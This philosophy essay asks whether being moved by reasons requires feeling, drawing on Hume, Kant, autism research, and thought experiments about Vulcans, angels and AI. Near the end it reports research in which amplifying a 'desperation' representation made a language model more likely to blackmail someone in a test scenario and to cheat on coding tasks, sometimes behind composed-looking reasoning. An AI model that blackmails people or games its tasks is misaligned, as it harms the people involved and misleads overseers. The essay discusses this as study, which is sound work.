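Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith turned the argument into a puzzle, which Driver describes in *Caring and Empathy* (2010). If empathy is the only source of morality, people without empathy should have no morality. But autistic people are said to lack empathy, and they have a sense of morality. Kennett responds by rejecting the claim that empathy is the only source of morality. Deborah Barnbaum instead denies that autistic people are full moral agents, a conclusion that an autistic writer disputes in *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020). The sentimentalist Michael Slote, whom Driver quotes, suspects that some autistic people do have empathy, since many are strongly attached to animals. He adds that the people in Kennett's examples seem to want to fit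 in or please others, which he doesn't count as genuinely moral motivation.

Kennett's solution is better than Barnbaum's, because it is much more obvious that some autistic people care about doing right than that nobody could care about it without empathy. But in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, de Vignemont and Frith ask whether autism challenges a Humean view at all. The answer depends on what Hume thought empathy was for.

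### What Hume meant by sympathy

Hume used "sympathy" to mean the process that carries a feeling from one person to another, not pity or any other particular emotion. In the part of the *Treatise* where he introduces the general point of view, he compares people to strings wound equally tight, so that when one moves, the others move too. On his account, we don't perceive another person's passion directly but infer it from its causes or effects, such as a tone of voice. The idea of the passion then becomes so lively that it turns into the passion itself. Hume says that the sight of surgeons laying out their instruments would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began.

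Suppose the shopper comes back and sees the cashier counting the till for the third time. The shopper infers that the cashier is worried, and the idea of this worry becomes a slight worry of the shopper's own. Psychologists would now call the inference cognitive empathy and the resulting feeling affective empathy. Someone who has trouble with the inference may not feel this worry when watching the cashier, but may feel it at once if a colleague says, "She has to make up the shortfall herself." Hume's account allows the feeling to arise from such an explanation as well as from watching the cashier.

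Hume uses sympathy mainly to explain moral approval. We approve of generosity because we sympathise with the people it benefits, and of justice because we sympathise with the public, whose interest it serves. His argument that reason alone motivates nobody relies on passions in general and doesn't mention sympathy. Many passions, such as hunger, resentment and love of life, don't have to come from anyone else. If Kennett's premises are true, they count against Hume's account of how people come to approve of honesty, but not against his theory of motivation.

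Even Hume's account of approval has some protection, because he thought that education strengthens people's regard for justice. An autistic child could become attached to honesty through the teaching of parents who had plenty of sympathy themselves. But Hume also said that teachers could never give anyone moral ideas if nature had not supplied the materials, and by these he chiefly meant sympathy. An autistic person who cared deeply about honesty but had never had any sympathy would be an anomaly for him.

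### From lacking empathy to lacking feeling

Kennett's argument needs a further premise to refute the wider claim that moral motivation requires affect. It must assume that the concern for reasons she finds in autistic people is not itself affective, and nothing in the five steps supports this. Even when autistic people have little empathy, they have many other feelings, including fear, delight, loyalty to a friend and fury at a broken promise, so the argument doesn't describe anyone who acts morally without affect.

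The comparison with psychopaths also has a weakness. Kennett treats both autistic people and psychopaths as lacking empathy. But according to Scholten van Aschat, there is wide agreement that psychopaths read other people well and don't respond with feeling, whereas most researchers think autistic people's main difficulty is in reading others. Psychopaths may also be bad at reasoning about what to do, as Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason*. Maibom concludes that rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as sentimentalists can.

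The comparison therefore comes out differently depending on which kind of empathy autistic people lack.

| | Reads others' feelings | Responds with feeling | Minds acting against reasons | Has moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Autistic people, if they lack both kinds of empathy | With difficulty | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Autistic people, if they lack only cognitive empathy | With difficulty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

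If autistic people lack both cognitive and affective empathy, they resemble psychopaths in responding to others with little feeling, and reverence for reason is the obvious candidate to explain the moral difference between the two groups. If they lack only cognitive empathy, they differ from psychopaths both in feeling for others and in caring about reasons. Either difference could then explain why autistic people have moral concern and psychopaths don't, and a Humean will naturally choose feeling for others.

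### McGeer on the love of order

McGeer's *Varieties of moral agency* was part of an exchange about Kennett's argument in a 2008 collection on the neuroscience of morality. McGeer accepted that autistic people can be moral agents without much empathy but looked for other feelings that might move them. In Scholten van Aschat's summary, McGeer thinks that people need reason to control their impulses, to understand why some ends are more valuable than others and to find the best way of achieving them. But which of these ends people pursue depends on what matters most to them emotionally.

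McGeer distinguishes three concerns that give ends this emotional importance. People care about the well-being of others, their own place in society, and what McGeer calls "cosmic" structure, meaning whether things in general are as they should be. Everyone has all three concerns, but in different proportions. Autistic people often find social life confusing and hard to predict, and McGeer suggests that this gives them an unusually strong passion for order. Scholten van Aschat gives the example of pupils who push in front of another pupil in the lunch queue. One classmate objects out of pity, while an autistic classmate may object just as firmly because pushing in is unfair and disrupts the queue's order.

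McGeer also doubts whether Kennett can infer reverence for reason from the way autistic people keep to rules, because they might simply like rules. According to Scholten van Aschat, the American philosopher John Deigh has the same doubt. This doubt can be tested, at least in principle. If a shopper cared only about order, they would be satisfied if the cashier altered the sales record to match what was in the till, whereas a shopper who cared about whose money it was would still want to hand over the 20 pounds. Kennett's evidence that autistic people revise their principles when they learn of other people's interests suggests that many of them are like the second shopper, since someone who loved rules for their own sake would have no reason to welcome the revision.

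Heidi Maibom replied that McGeer had not shown what was *moral* about a concern for cosmic order, since tidying a bedroom or reading about gravity might satisfy it. Maibom thought the ordinary concern for one's place in society would explain autistic people's love of order just as well, because predictable surroundings make social life less frightening. Unlike Slote, she didn't think this motive would disqualify them as moral agents. Someone who obeys a police order not to bring fireworks to a football match can deserve moral credit, provided they would stop obeying if the order conflicted with morality.

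More recent work makes both Maibom's explanation and Slote's less likely. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found across several studies that autistic participants endorsed loyalty, respect for authority and other "binding" moral values, which hold groups together, less than other people did. Autistic participants also reported less of the emotions that come from comparing oneself with others. According to *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, autistic people generally care about being able to justify their actions to others but depend less on having their judgments approved, and their consistency can protect them when the people around them bend the rules. People who mainly wanted to fit in would be unlikely to behave this way.

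### Whether McGeer concedes the point to rationalism

Maibom's more serious charge is that McGeer's theory is sentimentalist only in name. On McGeer's account, a person is a moral agent because they can put their own interests below larger ends, and reason enables them to see what those ends are and why they matter. Feeling then selects among ends that reason has already approved. Maibom concludes that McGeer's theory is Kennett's with some passions added.

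This charge is about half right. A Humean can allow that people need reason to control their impulses and to find means to their ends. Hume himself described calm passions overcoming violent ones and explained why people call this reason. He could also accept that reasoning changes which ends a person considers, but not that it shows some ends to be more valuable than others, because he held that preferring one's lesser good is not contrary to reason. If McGeer means that we discover through reason what is worth caring about, she has given up a good deal of Hume, but not his claim about motivation, as long as a person can see that an end is valuable and remain unmoved until some feeling makes it matter.

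Maibom's charge also conflates why the shopper goes back to the till with why going back deserves moral credit. A theory of moral agency has to explain both. The shopper might go back out of a passion for order, and deserve credit because that passion was directed at something reason could endorse. Scholten van Aschat argues that if reason already supplies the moral ends, the feelings may be redundant. But even if reason alone makes an action right, it may not be enough to motivate anyone to act.

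Deigh objects to Kennett, as Scholten van Aschat reports, that reason can't supply the ends until a person gives other people's interests equal weight, which he thinks requires empathy. Kant's test is whether everyone could adopt a principle. A person who counts other people's interests for nothing can apply this test, notice that others would object, and not see why that matters. Deigh has a good point about the test, but I don't think empathy is necessary, because someone might count a cashier's interests equally out of a sense of fairness, without imagining what it is like to be a cashier.

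### Kennett's reply

In *Reasons, Reverence, and Value*, Kennett (2008) answered that her critics had misunderstood reverence for reason. According to Scholten van Aschat, Kennett describes it as a disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons, not as a single motive, such as a feeling of awe at the moral law that pushes a person to tell the truth. People can feel respect for another culture's dress code without thinking that it gives them a reason to dress that way. Kennett compares the disposition to empathy, which makes people liable to have certain feelings but isn't itself a feeling.

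This is a fair answer to anyone who looked for one special emotion in autistic people and didn't find it. It also makes reverence for reason much the same as concern for reasons, which is a disposition too. But many dispositions are affective. Irritability, for example, is a disposition to feel annoyed, even though an irritable person may be calm all morning. So whether reverence for reason is affective depends on what it disposes people to do and feel.

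Kennett's later work suggests that it does dispose people to feel something. In a 2010 paper that Scholten van Aschat summarises, Kennett discusses *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their principles. Kennett thinks this discomfort moves people to bring the two back into line, and that autistic people have it to a high degree while psychopaths seem hardly to have it at all. It differs from a response to someone else's distress. Scholten van Aschat gives the example of a daughter who lies to her mother about having stayed out all night. The daughter is uneasy about the lie because she thinks lying is wrong, and this unease is distinct from the shame she feels when her mother sees through the story and looks disappointed.

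The unease is an affective state because it marks the lie as bad and prepares the daughter to put it right. She could feel it without any empathy for her mother. If reverence for reason works this way in autistic people, Kennett's best explanation of their moral motivation already includes affect. This is not a problem for Kennett, who never denied that feelings matter and whose reading of Kant includes moral feeling, as Kant's own work does. But it means that nobody can use Kennett's autistic examples to show that people can be moral without feeling.

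### Driver's answer for the sentimentalist

Driver thinks that sentimentalists never needed empathy. She distinguishes several things people call empathy. One is taking up another person's point of view, which both a successful con artist and someone good at comforting the bereaved can do. Another is catching other people's feelings, which isn't always helpful. A doctor deciding which of many injured people to treat first would be overwhelmed if she felt what they all felt. Feeling sorry for someone is different again, since one can feel sorry for a patient who isn't sad because he doesn't yet know he is dying.

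On Driver's view, sentimentalism requires that people care about what is good and don't merely recognise that reason demands it. Autistic people do care about others' suffering and happiness, even if they have difficulty finding out what would help. Driver adds a second level from Hume. Animals may feel sympathy, but people can also step back from their feelings and approve or correct them, for instance when they notice that they are favouring a friend. Driver thinks that autistic people do this too, and that they care about caring in the right way but often lack the information they would need to apply this higher-level concern. She suggests that this may be why many of them become so anxious in new situations, where they have to act before they have the information.

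This is the simplest sentimentalist answer to Kennett, and it fits the facts, but it is hard to distinguish from Kennett's own view. Driver says that the only caring moral agency requires is caring about doing the right thing. Kennett could accept nearly all of that and call it reverence for reason. They still differ over Driver's claim that reason is not the source of people's basic desires, which she regards as central to sentimentalism. The autistic cases don't support that claim. They show that people can care about doing right without much cognitive empathy, but they leave open whether those people came to care by seeing that they had reason to.

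### Dineen's answer for the Kantian

Dineen defends Kennett's conclusion while giving up one of Kennett's premises. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that autistic people have affective empathy, but claims that it doesn't guide them when they act morally.

Dineen's example is Anne, an autistic girl whose teacher is planning a class party with a disco. Anne is afraid of music and dancing, and on the morning of the party she breaks the CD, which upsets her classmates. Anne may well feel compassion for them, but she can't understand how anyone could be disappointed to miss a disco, and she doesn't know how to make things better. Dineen bases this interpretation on a 2013 study by Amie Senland and Ann Higgins-D'Alessandro. The autistic adolescents they studied saw themselves as compassionate but could not always use their compassion to decide what to do in difficult social situations, and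 they reported more personal distress than other adolescents. Dineen infers that feeling "is not doing the moral work" and may even make matters worse.

The inference is too quick, because Hume never thought that people could work out what to do from compassion alone. On his account, a passion supplies the impulse and reasoning finds the means, so a person with plenty of compassion and too little information should be distressed and not know how to help. Dineen describes Anne this way. If someone told Anne that her classmates love music, and she offered to lend them a CD and sit in the library, a Humean would say that compassion had been moving her all along.

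Dineen also discusses an experiment by Jing Li, Liqi Zhu and Michaela Gummerum (2014). Autistic and non-autistic children heard stories about a child who behaved well or badly, judged whether the child was nice or naughty, and then played repeated games with each kind of partner. Both groups judged correctly, and the autistic children judged harming others more severely. But the autistic children cooperated equally with naughty and nice partners, while the other children were more likely to cooperate with nice ones. Dineen mentions several possible explanations. The autistic children may not have realized that someone who has been naughty is likely to be naughty again, or they may have thought that everyone deserves fair treatment, which would fit a Kantian view well. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it recorded only the children's behavior, not their reasons for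 it.

Dineen's main argument is about who counts as a moral agent. She criticises fellow Kantians such as Nancy Sherman and Marcia Baron for making appropriate emotions so central that people who can't produce them when a situation calls for them would always fall short. She imagines an autistic Mr Darcy, from *Pride and Prejudice*, who has excellent principles but never acquires warmth. Dineen thinks he would still meet all of morality's requirements.

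That seems right, and it is a good reason not to define virtue by the emotions of the majority. But it doesn't show that Mr Darcy acts without affect. Dineen accepts that respect for the moral law comes with recognising a moral requirement, and on the affectivist reading of Kant, nobody could act from duty without that respect. Mr Darcy may therefore lack warmth and still have respect. Dineen wants to make feelings such as sympathy and compassion optional, but Hume's theory of motivation could do without those too.

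### What autistic people feel and what they report

How strongly the autistic cases count against Hume depends partly on whether Kennett was right that autistic people lack empathy. Research since 2002 has mostly contradicted her. Dineen reports that many researchers now think autistic people have affective empathy but impaired cognitive empathy, though some think both are impaired and others think only affective empathy is. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (2013) tested autistic adults on moral dilemmas that varied in how emotional they were, and concluded that their cognitive empathy was selectively impaired. According to *Empathy in autistic people*, later studies show that autistic people have empathy but often reach it through conscious reasoning, whereas other people do so automatically.

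In *What Autism Can Tell Us*, Felletti discusses an experiment in which autistic people did not distinguish between accidental and attempted harms as other people do. For example, a cashier might overcharge a customer by mistake, or try to overcharge but fail because they press the wrong key. Telling these cases apart morally requires considering what the cashier believed, so Felletti attributes the result to difficulty with taking another's perspective. Felletti concludes that studies of autism don't help us find out how the affective side of empathy influences moral reasoning. If so, neither side can use them to show whether moral concern depends on affective empathy.

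All of this concerns averages, but the claim that moral concern *requires* affective empathy would be false if even one person had the concern without the empathy. Some autistic people may be like that. To show this, researchers would have to measure affective empathy in individuals, which they usually do by asking people what they feel.

Asking people what they feel is especially unreliable here because of *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Emily Kinnaird, Catherine Stewart and Kate Tchanturia pooled earlier studies in 2019 and found it in about half of autistic participants and about 5 per cent of comparison participants. An autistic shopper with alexithymia might have a tight stomach and a strong urge to turn round, yet sincerely report feeling nothing. That report would be weaker evidence against a calm passion than the same report from someone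 good at naming their feelings. The adolescents who described themselves as compassionate may have been wrong for the same reason.

Alexithymia may also explain some of what researchers once attributed to autism. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received a painful stimulus. A region associated with empathy for pain responded less in people with more alexithymia, and after the researchers accounted for alexithymia, being autistic made no difference. This suggests that Kennett compared psychopaths with the wrong group. People with severe alexithymia and strong moral principles, autistic or not, would be a much better test of whether moral concern needs affective empathy. Even they would not lack affect, since someone who responds weakly to another person's pain can still feel very uneasy about their own dishonesty.

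### If concern for reasons is itself a feeling

If concern for reasons is a feeling, the autistic shopper isn't a counterexample to the claim that moral motivation requires feeling. On Hume's account, the shopper has a calm passion, and on Kant's, the shopper has respect for the moral law. But which parts of the case against Hume remain depends on which account is right.

Suppose Hume was right, and the autistic shopper is moved by a calm attachment to honesty, or to acting on reasons generally. That attachment is an affective state, so a broad sentimentalism such as Driver's or McGeer's survives. But it is not sympathy, so anyone who has it and has never had sympathy would still be a counterexample to a narrower sentimentalism, on which all moral concern must grow out of sympathy. Hume held both views, so he could be right about what moves people and wrong about where their moral approval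 comes from.

Suppose that Kant was right and the shopper's feeling is respect. Kennett can no longer argue that autistic people are moral *because* they can do without feeling, but she can keep her conclusion, since reason is still the source of the motive. Calling concern for reasons a feeling therefore removes one argument against Hume, but it gives him no argument against Kant, who predicted the shopper's unease.

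A third possibility is that concern for reasons is a motivational state without affect. An autistic person moved by such a state would be a counterexample to any sentimentalism that requires affect, but not to the Humean theory of motivation, because the state would count as a desire on that theory's thinnest definition of desire. But the evidence about autism gives no particular reason to believe this, since the people in Kennett's examples dislike inconsistency, get upset by unfairness and worry about having hurt someone.

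How autistic people change their minds might be better evidence of where their moral concern comes from. Kennett notes that they often adjust their behaviour when someone tells them what others want. Hume can explain this as easily as Kant can, because the autistic person has learned a new fact. A harder case for Hume would be an autistic person who knew all the relevant facts about farming, had never minded eating meat, and began to mind only after an argument convinced them that they had been inconsistent. A Humean would say that this person already cared about consistency, just as the shopper who was persuaded by argument to return small overpayments already cared about fairness. This is quite plausible, since many autistic people seem to dislike inconsistency strongly, but Kennett would then ask how caring about consistency differs from reverence for reason.

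## Whether a being without feelings could be moved by reasons

Everyone discussed so far has feelings of some kind. The autistic people in Kennett's examples dislike inconsistency, and even the patients who squeezed a handle only when instructed still reacted to money. Philosophers have therefore had to imagine beings without feelings to find out whether concern for reasons requires feeling at all.

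A being could lack feelings in three ways. It might have no conscious feelings, though unconscious processes might still mark things as good or bad for it. It might have no affective states at all, conscious or unconscious. Or it might have no motivational states, and so no disposition to bring anything about.

A being without motivational states could not act for a reason. If it somehow ended up with 20 pounds too much in change, it would still have the money afterwards, but it wouldn't be keeping it for a reason. It might know that the money belonged to the shop, but it probably couldn't deliberate about what to do, since thinking a problem through is itself something people do on purpose.

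A being with no disposition to act could still have emotions. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the local weather. They hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains, but they cannot move and have no disposition to. The most widely held theory of desire therefore implies that they don't want sunshine, a conclusion Strawson thought absurd. A defender of that theory could say that they would try to bring about sunshine if they could move and knew how to produce it, but Strawson's description rules this out. A Weather Watcher who saw someone pocket a shop's money might be indignant, but it could not have concern for reasons in the full sense, because that includes a readiness to act on them.

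### The holy will and the morally dead

Kant thought that reason could move a being that has no feeling of respect. The *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* describes a holy will, such as God's, which always does what reason recognises as good. Human beings may see that an action is necessary and still not do it, so the principles of reason are commands for them. A holy will needs no commands, and "ought" does not apply to it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant adds that only finite beings have incentives, interests and maxims, because all three presuppose "an internal obstacle" to overcome.

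A shopper with a holy will would see that the 20 pounds belonged to the shop and take it back. This shopper would feel no respect for the moral law, because the thought of dinner would not tempt them and they would have no self-conceit for the law to humble.

Kant says that a holy will would follow the moral law without any feeling of respect for it. He also says that a human being with no moral feeling would be "morally dead", and that this person's humanity would dissolve into "mere animality". The two claims are consistent because a holy will has no inclinations that could oppose the law, whereas a morally dead person still has inclinations such as hunger, vanity and fear. A morally dead shopper who received too much change could recite the rule against keeping other people's money but would not feel bound by it. The shopper would return the money only out of fear of security cameras or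 some other inclination.

Kant did not think that people could make themselves holy by practice, because they will always have needs that can conflict with what they ought to do. He calls it "a very beautiful thing" to be just from love of order, a motive close to the one McGeer finds in many autistic people. But he thinks that anyone who relies on this motive alone is behaving like a volunteer who needs no orders.

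Kant also denies that struggling against temptation makes people better than beings who never feel any. He adapts two lines by the poet Albrecht von Haller that rank man, with all his failings, above "angels void of will". Kant calls this ranking an illusion that arises because people can measure moral strength only by the obstacles it overcomes. The holy shopper is therefore no worse for having found it easy to return the money.

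A remark in Kant's lectures on metaphysics seems to contradict this. According to the notes, rational beings without any capacity for pleasure and displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them", a view much like Hume's. The notes probably date from the 1770s, before Kant had worked out his account of respect, so he may have changed his mind. Or he may have thought that God has a kind of satisfaction that doesn't come through the senses. In that case a holy will would not be an example of a being that acts on reasons without affective states. The first explanation fits Kant's published works better, where he says that the thought of the good is enough to determine a holy will and mentions no satisfaction.

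Even so, God's will may be a poor guide to other beings without feelings. Tizzard (2017), in *Sense-Dependent Rationalism*, argues that feelings of pleasure supply human reason with particular aims. On this reading of Kant, people can use the moral law to judge which of their aims are good, but they cannot get aims from the law alone. God's mind doesn't depend on receiving anything from outside, so God doesn't need feelings to supply aims. Kant occasionally mentions angels, which are finite but have no senses, though Tizzard thinks we can say very little about how they would think.

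Suppose an angel without feelings received too much change. It would not want to spend the money on dinner, so it would have no plan to keep it that the moral law could forbid. It might still aim to meet other people's needs, which it could learn about without having needs of its own. Kant holds that everyone has a duty to adopt other people's happiness as an end. If an angel can do so without feeling pleasure, then the feelings that give morality much of its point could all belong to other people.

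### A being that reasons well but has no morality

In *Religion Within The Bounds Of Sheer Reason* (1793), Kant describes a being with desires and excellent reasoning but no idea of morality. It works out which combination of its desires would satisfy it most overall and how to achieve it, but it never suspects that there could be a moral law that moves people by itself. Kant thinks nobody could argue this being into morality. If people did not already have the law within them, he says, no amount of reasoning would produce it.

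Kant therefore distinguishes two human capacities. One is the ability to use reason to serve self-love, as people do when they compare their own fortunes with their neighbours'. The other, which he calls the predisposition to personality, is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive. The calculating being has only the first capacity.

This being does respond to some reasons. If it were the shopper, it would start back to return the money if it noticed a camera, then turn around if it learned the camera was broken. So a being can have both feelings and intelligence without being concerned about moral reasons.

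Hume could agree and say that the being lacks benevolence and an attachment to justice. Kant says that it lacks a further kind of reason that issues laws and doesn't merely serve desires. But he admits that no argument could make up for the lack. If two beings reason equally well about everything else, and only one of them thinks the shop's ownership of the money settles what to do, the difference looks more like one in what they care about than in how well they think. Kant needs an independent way to show that it is a difference in reason, and he doesn't give one in the footnote.

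### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes beings that seem closer to ordinary people than God or angels are. These "philosophical Vulcans" consciously see, think and act but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, have emotions and learn to control them. Chalmers knows of no human being who is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, comes about halfway, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

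Chalmers mainly wants to show that killing a Vulcan would be as wrong as killing a human being. His argument depends on Vulcans having goals. They would not eat good food for enjoyment, but Chalmers thinks they could pursue science or help the people around them because they judged it important. A Vulcan shopper could return the 20 pounds for the same reason as the shopper who felt nothing on the walk back, and would also feel nothing if the shop was closed.

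Chalmers answers the objection that nobody could have a motive without affect by pointing out that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. This is true, but those people can still feel pleasure and displeasure, and that capacity may have shaped what they are disposed to do. Someone who feels nothing while taking the bins out might be very annoyed if the bins were left to overflow. Such cases do not show that the person would still have the motive after losing the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure.

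Chalmers also appeals to Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. If the brain has separate systems for the two, motivation may not need pleasure. But this kind of wanting is probably an affective state even without pleasure.

The definition of a Vulcan excludes only *conscious* affect, so a Vulcan who returns the money might be moved by unconscious affect of the kind Carruthers describes, or only by the judgment that the money should go back. The first kind of Vulcan is fairly easy to believe in and poses no problem for Humeans who accept that affect can go unnoticed. The second would refute the view that concern for reasons is always affective, but the only evidence that such a Vulcan is possible is that people can describe one without obvious contradiction.

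Luke Roelofs is undecided about whether Vulcans, conscious beings without affect, are possible. Shepherd reports in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* that some accounts of how consciousness relates to motivation would rule them out, and that Roelofs finds these accounts "neither obviously correct nor obviously false". Roelofs suggests that a being has moral status because it has conscious states that motivate it. These include pleasure and pain, but may also include beliefs about what is valuable. Roelofs can therefore allow that Vulcans matter morally, if they are possible, without first deciding whether a belief can motivate them.

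A Vulcan is also harder to imagine than it first seems. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies stresses that a Vulcan would lack every way of feeling pleased or displeased, not only bodily pleasure and pain. Shepherd observes that human thinking is full of mildly pleasant and unpleasant experiences, such as curiosity, mental effort and the sense that an idea is coming easily. A Vulcan scientist would never find a problem intriguing or a calculation tedious, and would work on it only because they judged that the answer mattered. Shepherd still hesitates to call Vulcans impossible, since people talk quite naturally about unconscious desires.

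David DeGrazia's example is closer to Kant. He imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who aim to do certain things only because those things are right. DeGrazia doubts whether "aims" and "values" are the right words, because the angels don't care emotionally whether they succeed. Jonathan Birch, whom Shepherd also quotes, thinks a rational being has interests in its projects if it can reflect on them and endorse them, even if failure would never frustrate it.

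The disagreement over whether a being without feelings could be moved by reasons is partly about what it takes to care. On Jaworska's account, which ties caring to a readiness to feel, DeGrazia's unfeeling angels would not care whether reasons supported their actions. They could still act on those reasons. An angel would set out to return the 20 pounds, and would stop halfway if it remembered that the shop owed it a refund. If the shop burned down before the angel arrived, the angel would not mind. It would lack part of people's ordinary concern for reasons, but it would be odd to deny that it had been acting for a reason.

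Humeans and rationalists disagree about whether the angel, which has no feelings, would still need a desire in order to act on reasons. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, holds that people can reflect on courses of action that none of their desires yet favours, and that the judgments they reach can guide what they do. A Humean will answer that the angel must already have had a desire to do whatever it judged right. Taking away the angel's feelings doesn't settle the dispute, because that desire might be only a disposition, which the angel could have without feeling anything.

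Smithies raises a different difficulty, about normative reasons. According to Chalmers, Smithies holds that only affect can ultimately justify action. A Vulcan may believe that science is important, but that belief can justify action only if something else justifies the belief, and Smithies thinks the chain of justification has to end in feeling. Chalmers replies that the same argument would threaten mathematical beliefs, and that some judgments of value may need no further support. The shopper's case also suggests a simpler reply. If the cashier will be distressed about the missing money, it is hard to see why this should be a reason only for people who can feel distress themselves.

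### Whether machines have desires or act for reasons

Chalmers thinks artificial systems may be the nearest thing to Vulcans that anyone will meet, because engineers know more about building perception and thought than about building affect. Some researchers have proposed equating affect with reward in systems that learn from rewards, but there is little agreement about this. It is also an open question whether any such system is conscious, though a system might act for reasons even if it is not.

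Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser denied that machines could be moved by reasons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets. If acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, as Davidson thought, then a machine that has neither cannot do it. The machine also cannot act for a reason if that means taking a consideration to count in favour of the action. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent to the moral reasons behind them. Even if the soldier never kills anyone unlawfully, something seems wrong with sending him to make decisions about life and death.

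Their argument depends on machines having no beliefs or desires, and other philosophers have since questioned that. Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) discusses systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some also use a model of their surroundings to predict the results of different actions before choosing one. Butlin thinks it reasonable to say that these systems act for reasons. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some programs built around language models have beliefs and desires. These programs keep a written record of what they observe, draw conclusions from it and make plans. In one simulated town, the creators gave a character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the character then invited guests and decorated the café. On a dispositional theory such as Smith's, it is natural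 to say that the character wanted to hold the party.

These arguments make it plausible that artificial systems have motivational states, but they don't show that any system has concern for reasons. A program that plans a party because its instructions mention one may resemble Quinn's man who turns on radios. A system would give better evidence of concern for reasons if it called off the party on learning that the café's owner was in hospital, when nothing in its instructions covered such a case.

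Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, goes further and argues that a being with no conscious experience could act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Semler claims that moral agents need to be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that none of these four capacities requires consciousness. Coetsee, who makes moral understanding depend on experience, would disagree about the last. An artificial system, like the version of Silas who has merely been taught the correct moral theory, might give excellent answers about right and wrong and be indifferent to them. But the natural way to find out would be to see what it does when the answers are inconvenient, which tests its dispositions and not its experiences.

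### Emotion representations in language models

Researchers can examine and alter the inside of a language model in ways nobody can with a person. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a team at the AI company Anthropic looked for patterns of activity in one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that corresponded to emotions such as fear, calm and desperation. They found the patterns by having the model write stories about characters with each emotion, then strengthened or weakened them and watched what the model did.

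When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. In some cases, heightened desperation made the model cheat more while its written reasoning remained composed. This is a little like Hume's distinction between a passion's strength and the disturbance it causes, although composed writing doesn't rule out disturbance inside.

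The patterns contribute to the model's motivational states because they change what it tends to do. Whether they are affective states is less clear. They may represent the emotions of whatever character the model is writing about or playing, rather than the model's own state. An actor's understanding of how a desperate man behaves can shape a whole performance without the actor being desperate. However, the pattern for desperation made the model itself take shortcuts that it would otherwise have avoided, as an affective state would. The experiments cannot show whether the model feels anything, and the researchers did not claim that it does.

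The same method might allow something like the experiment with the drugged shopper. Researchers could suppress every emotion pattern they had found in a model, check that it still judged correctly what it ought to do, and see whether it acted on that judgment. If it did, that would be some evidence that a system can follow reasons without affect. A Humean could object that the researchers had missed a pattern, or that training had given the model a disposition that amounts to a desire. The result would also be weak evidence about people, whose brains may depend on affect even if a machine does not.

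### What Hume and Kant imply about such a system

Suppose an artificial system handles a shop's accounts, discovers that the shop has overcharged a customer by 20 pounds, and arranges a refund that nobody asked for. Suppose also that the system never feels anything.

On a strict reading of Hume, the system was not moved by a reason. A system that feels nothing would have neither passions nor the inner impression that Hume calls the will, so its refund would no more be an act of will than the striking of a clock. However, in the *Treatise*, Hume observes that animals behave as people do in similar circumstances and infers that they reason too, and one could try to infer in the same way that the system has passions. The inference is weaker for a machine trained on human writing, because it would resemble people in many respects whether or not it had passions.

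Humeans who treat desires as dispositions can accept that a system without feelings could be moved by reasons. On their view, if the system tends to bring about refunds when it finds overcharges, and adjusts its methods to that goal, it wants customers to get their money back. If it would also drop a refund on learning of a good reason against it, it has concern for reasons, or at least the part of that concern that consists in acting on them. Smith's more recent view is stricter because it makes affective dispositions part of a complete desire.

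On the intellectualist reading, Kant can allow that recognising a moral requirement would be enough to move the system, without any feeling. But the system would have to recognise the requirement as binding, not just classify refunds as correct. It would also have to be free. Kant thought that if people were free only because their own thoughts caused their actions, their freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, which keeps moving by itself once wound up. He would say the same of an accounting program unless he had reason to credit it with the deeper freedom that he thought people discover in themselves through the moral law.

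Lacking feelings would not make a language model a holy will in Kant's sense, because a holy will never does wrong and language models sometimes cheat. Something in a model can conflict with what it judges to be right, and in that respect it is more like a human being than like God.

This matters most on the affectivist reading, where people need respect because their inclinations can oppose the law. If the accounting system's only goals were accuracy and fairness, it might not need anything like respect. But if it also had a strong disposition to meet its monthly target, and something like desperation grew as the deadline approached, then knowing that the customer was owed 20 pounds might not be enough. It would need a further state, produced by recognising the debt, that could compete with the desperation. Without one, it would be like Kant's morally dead human being, who knows the rule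 but acts on the strongest inclination.
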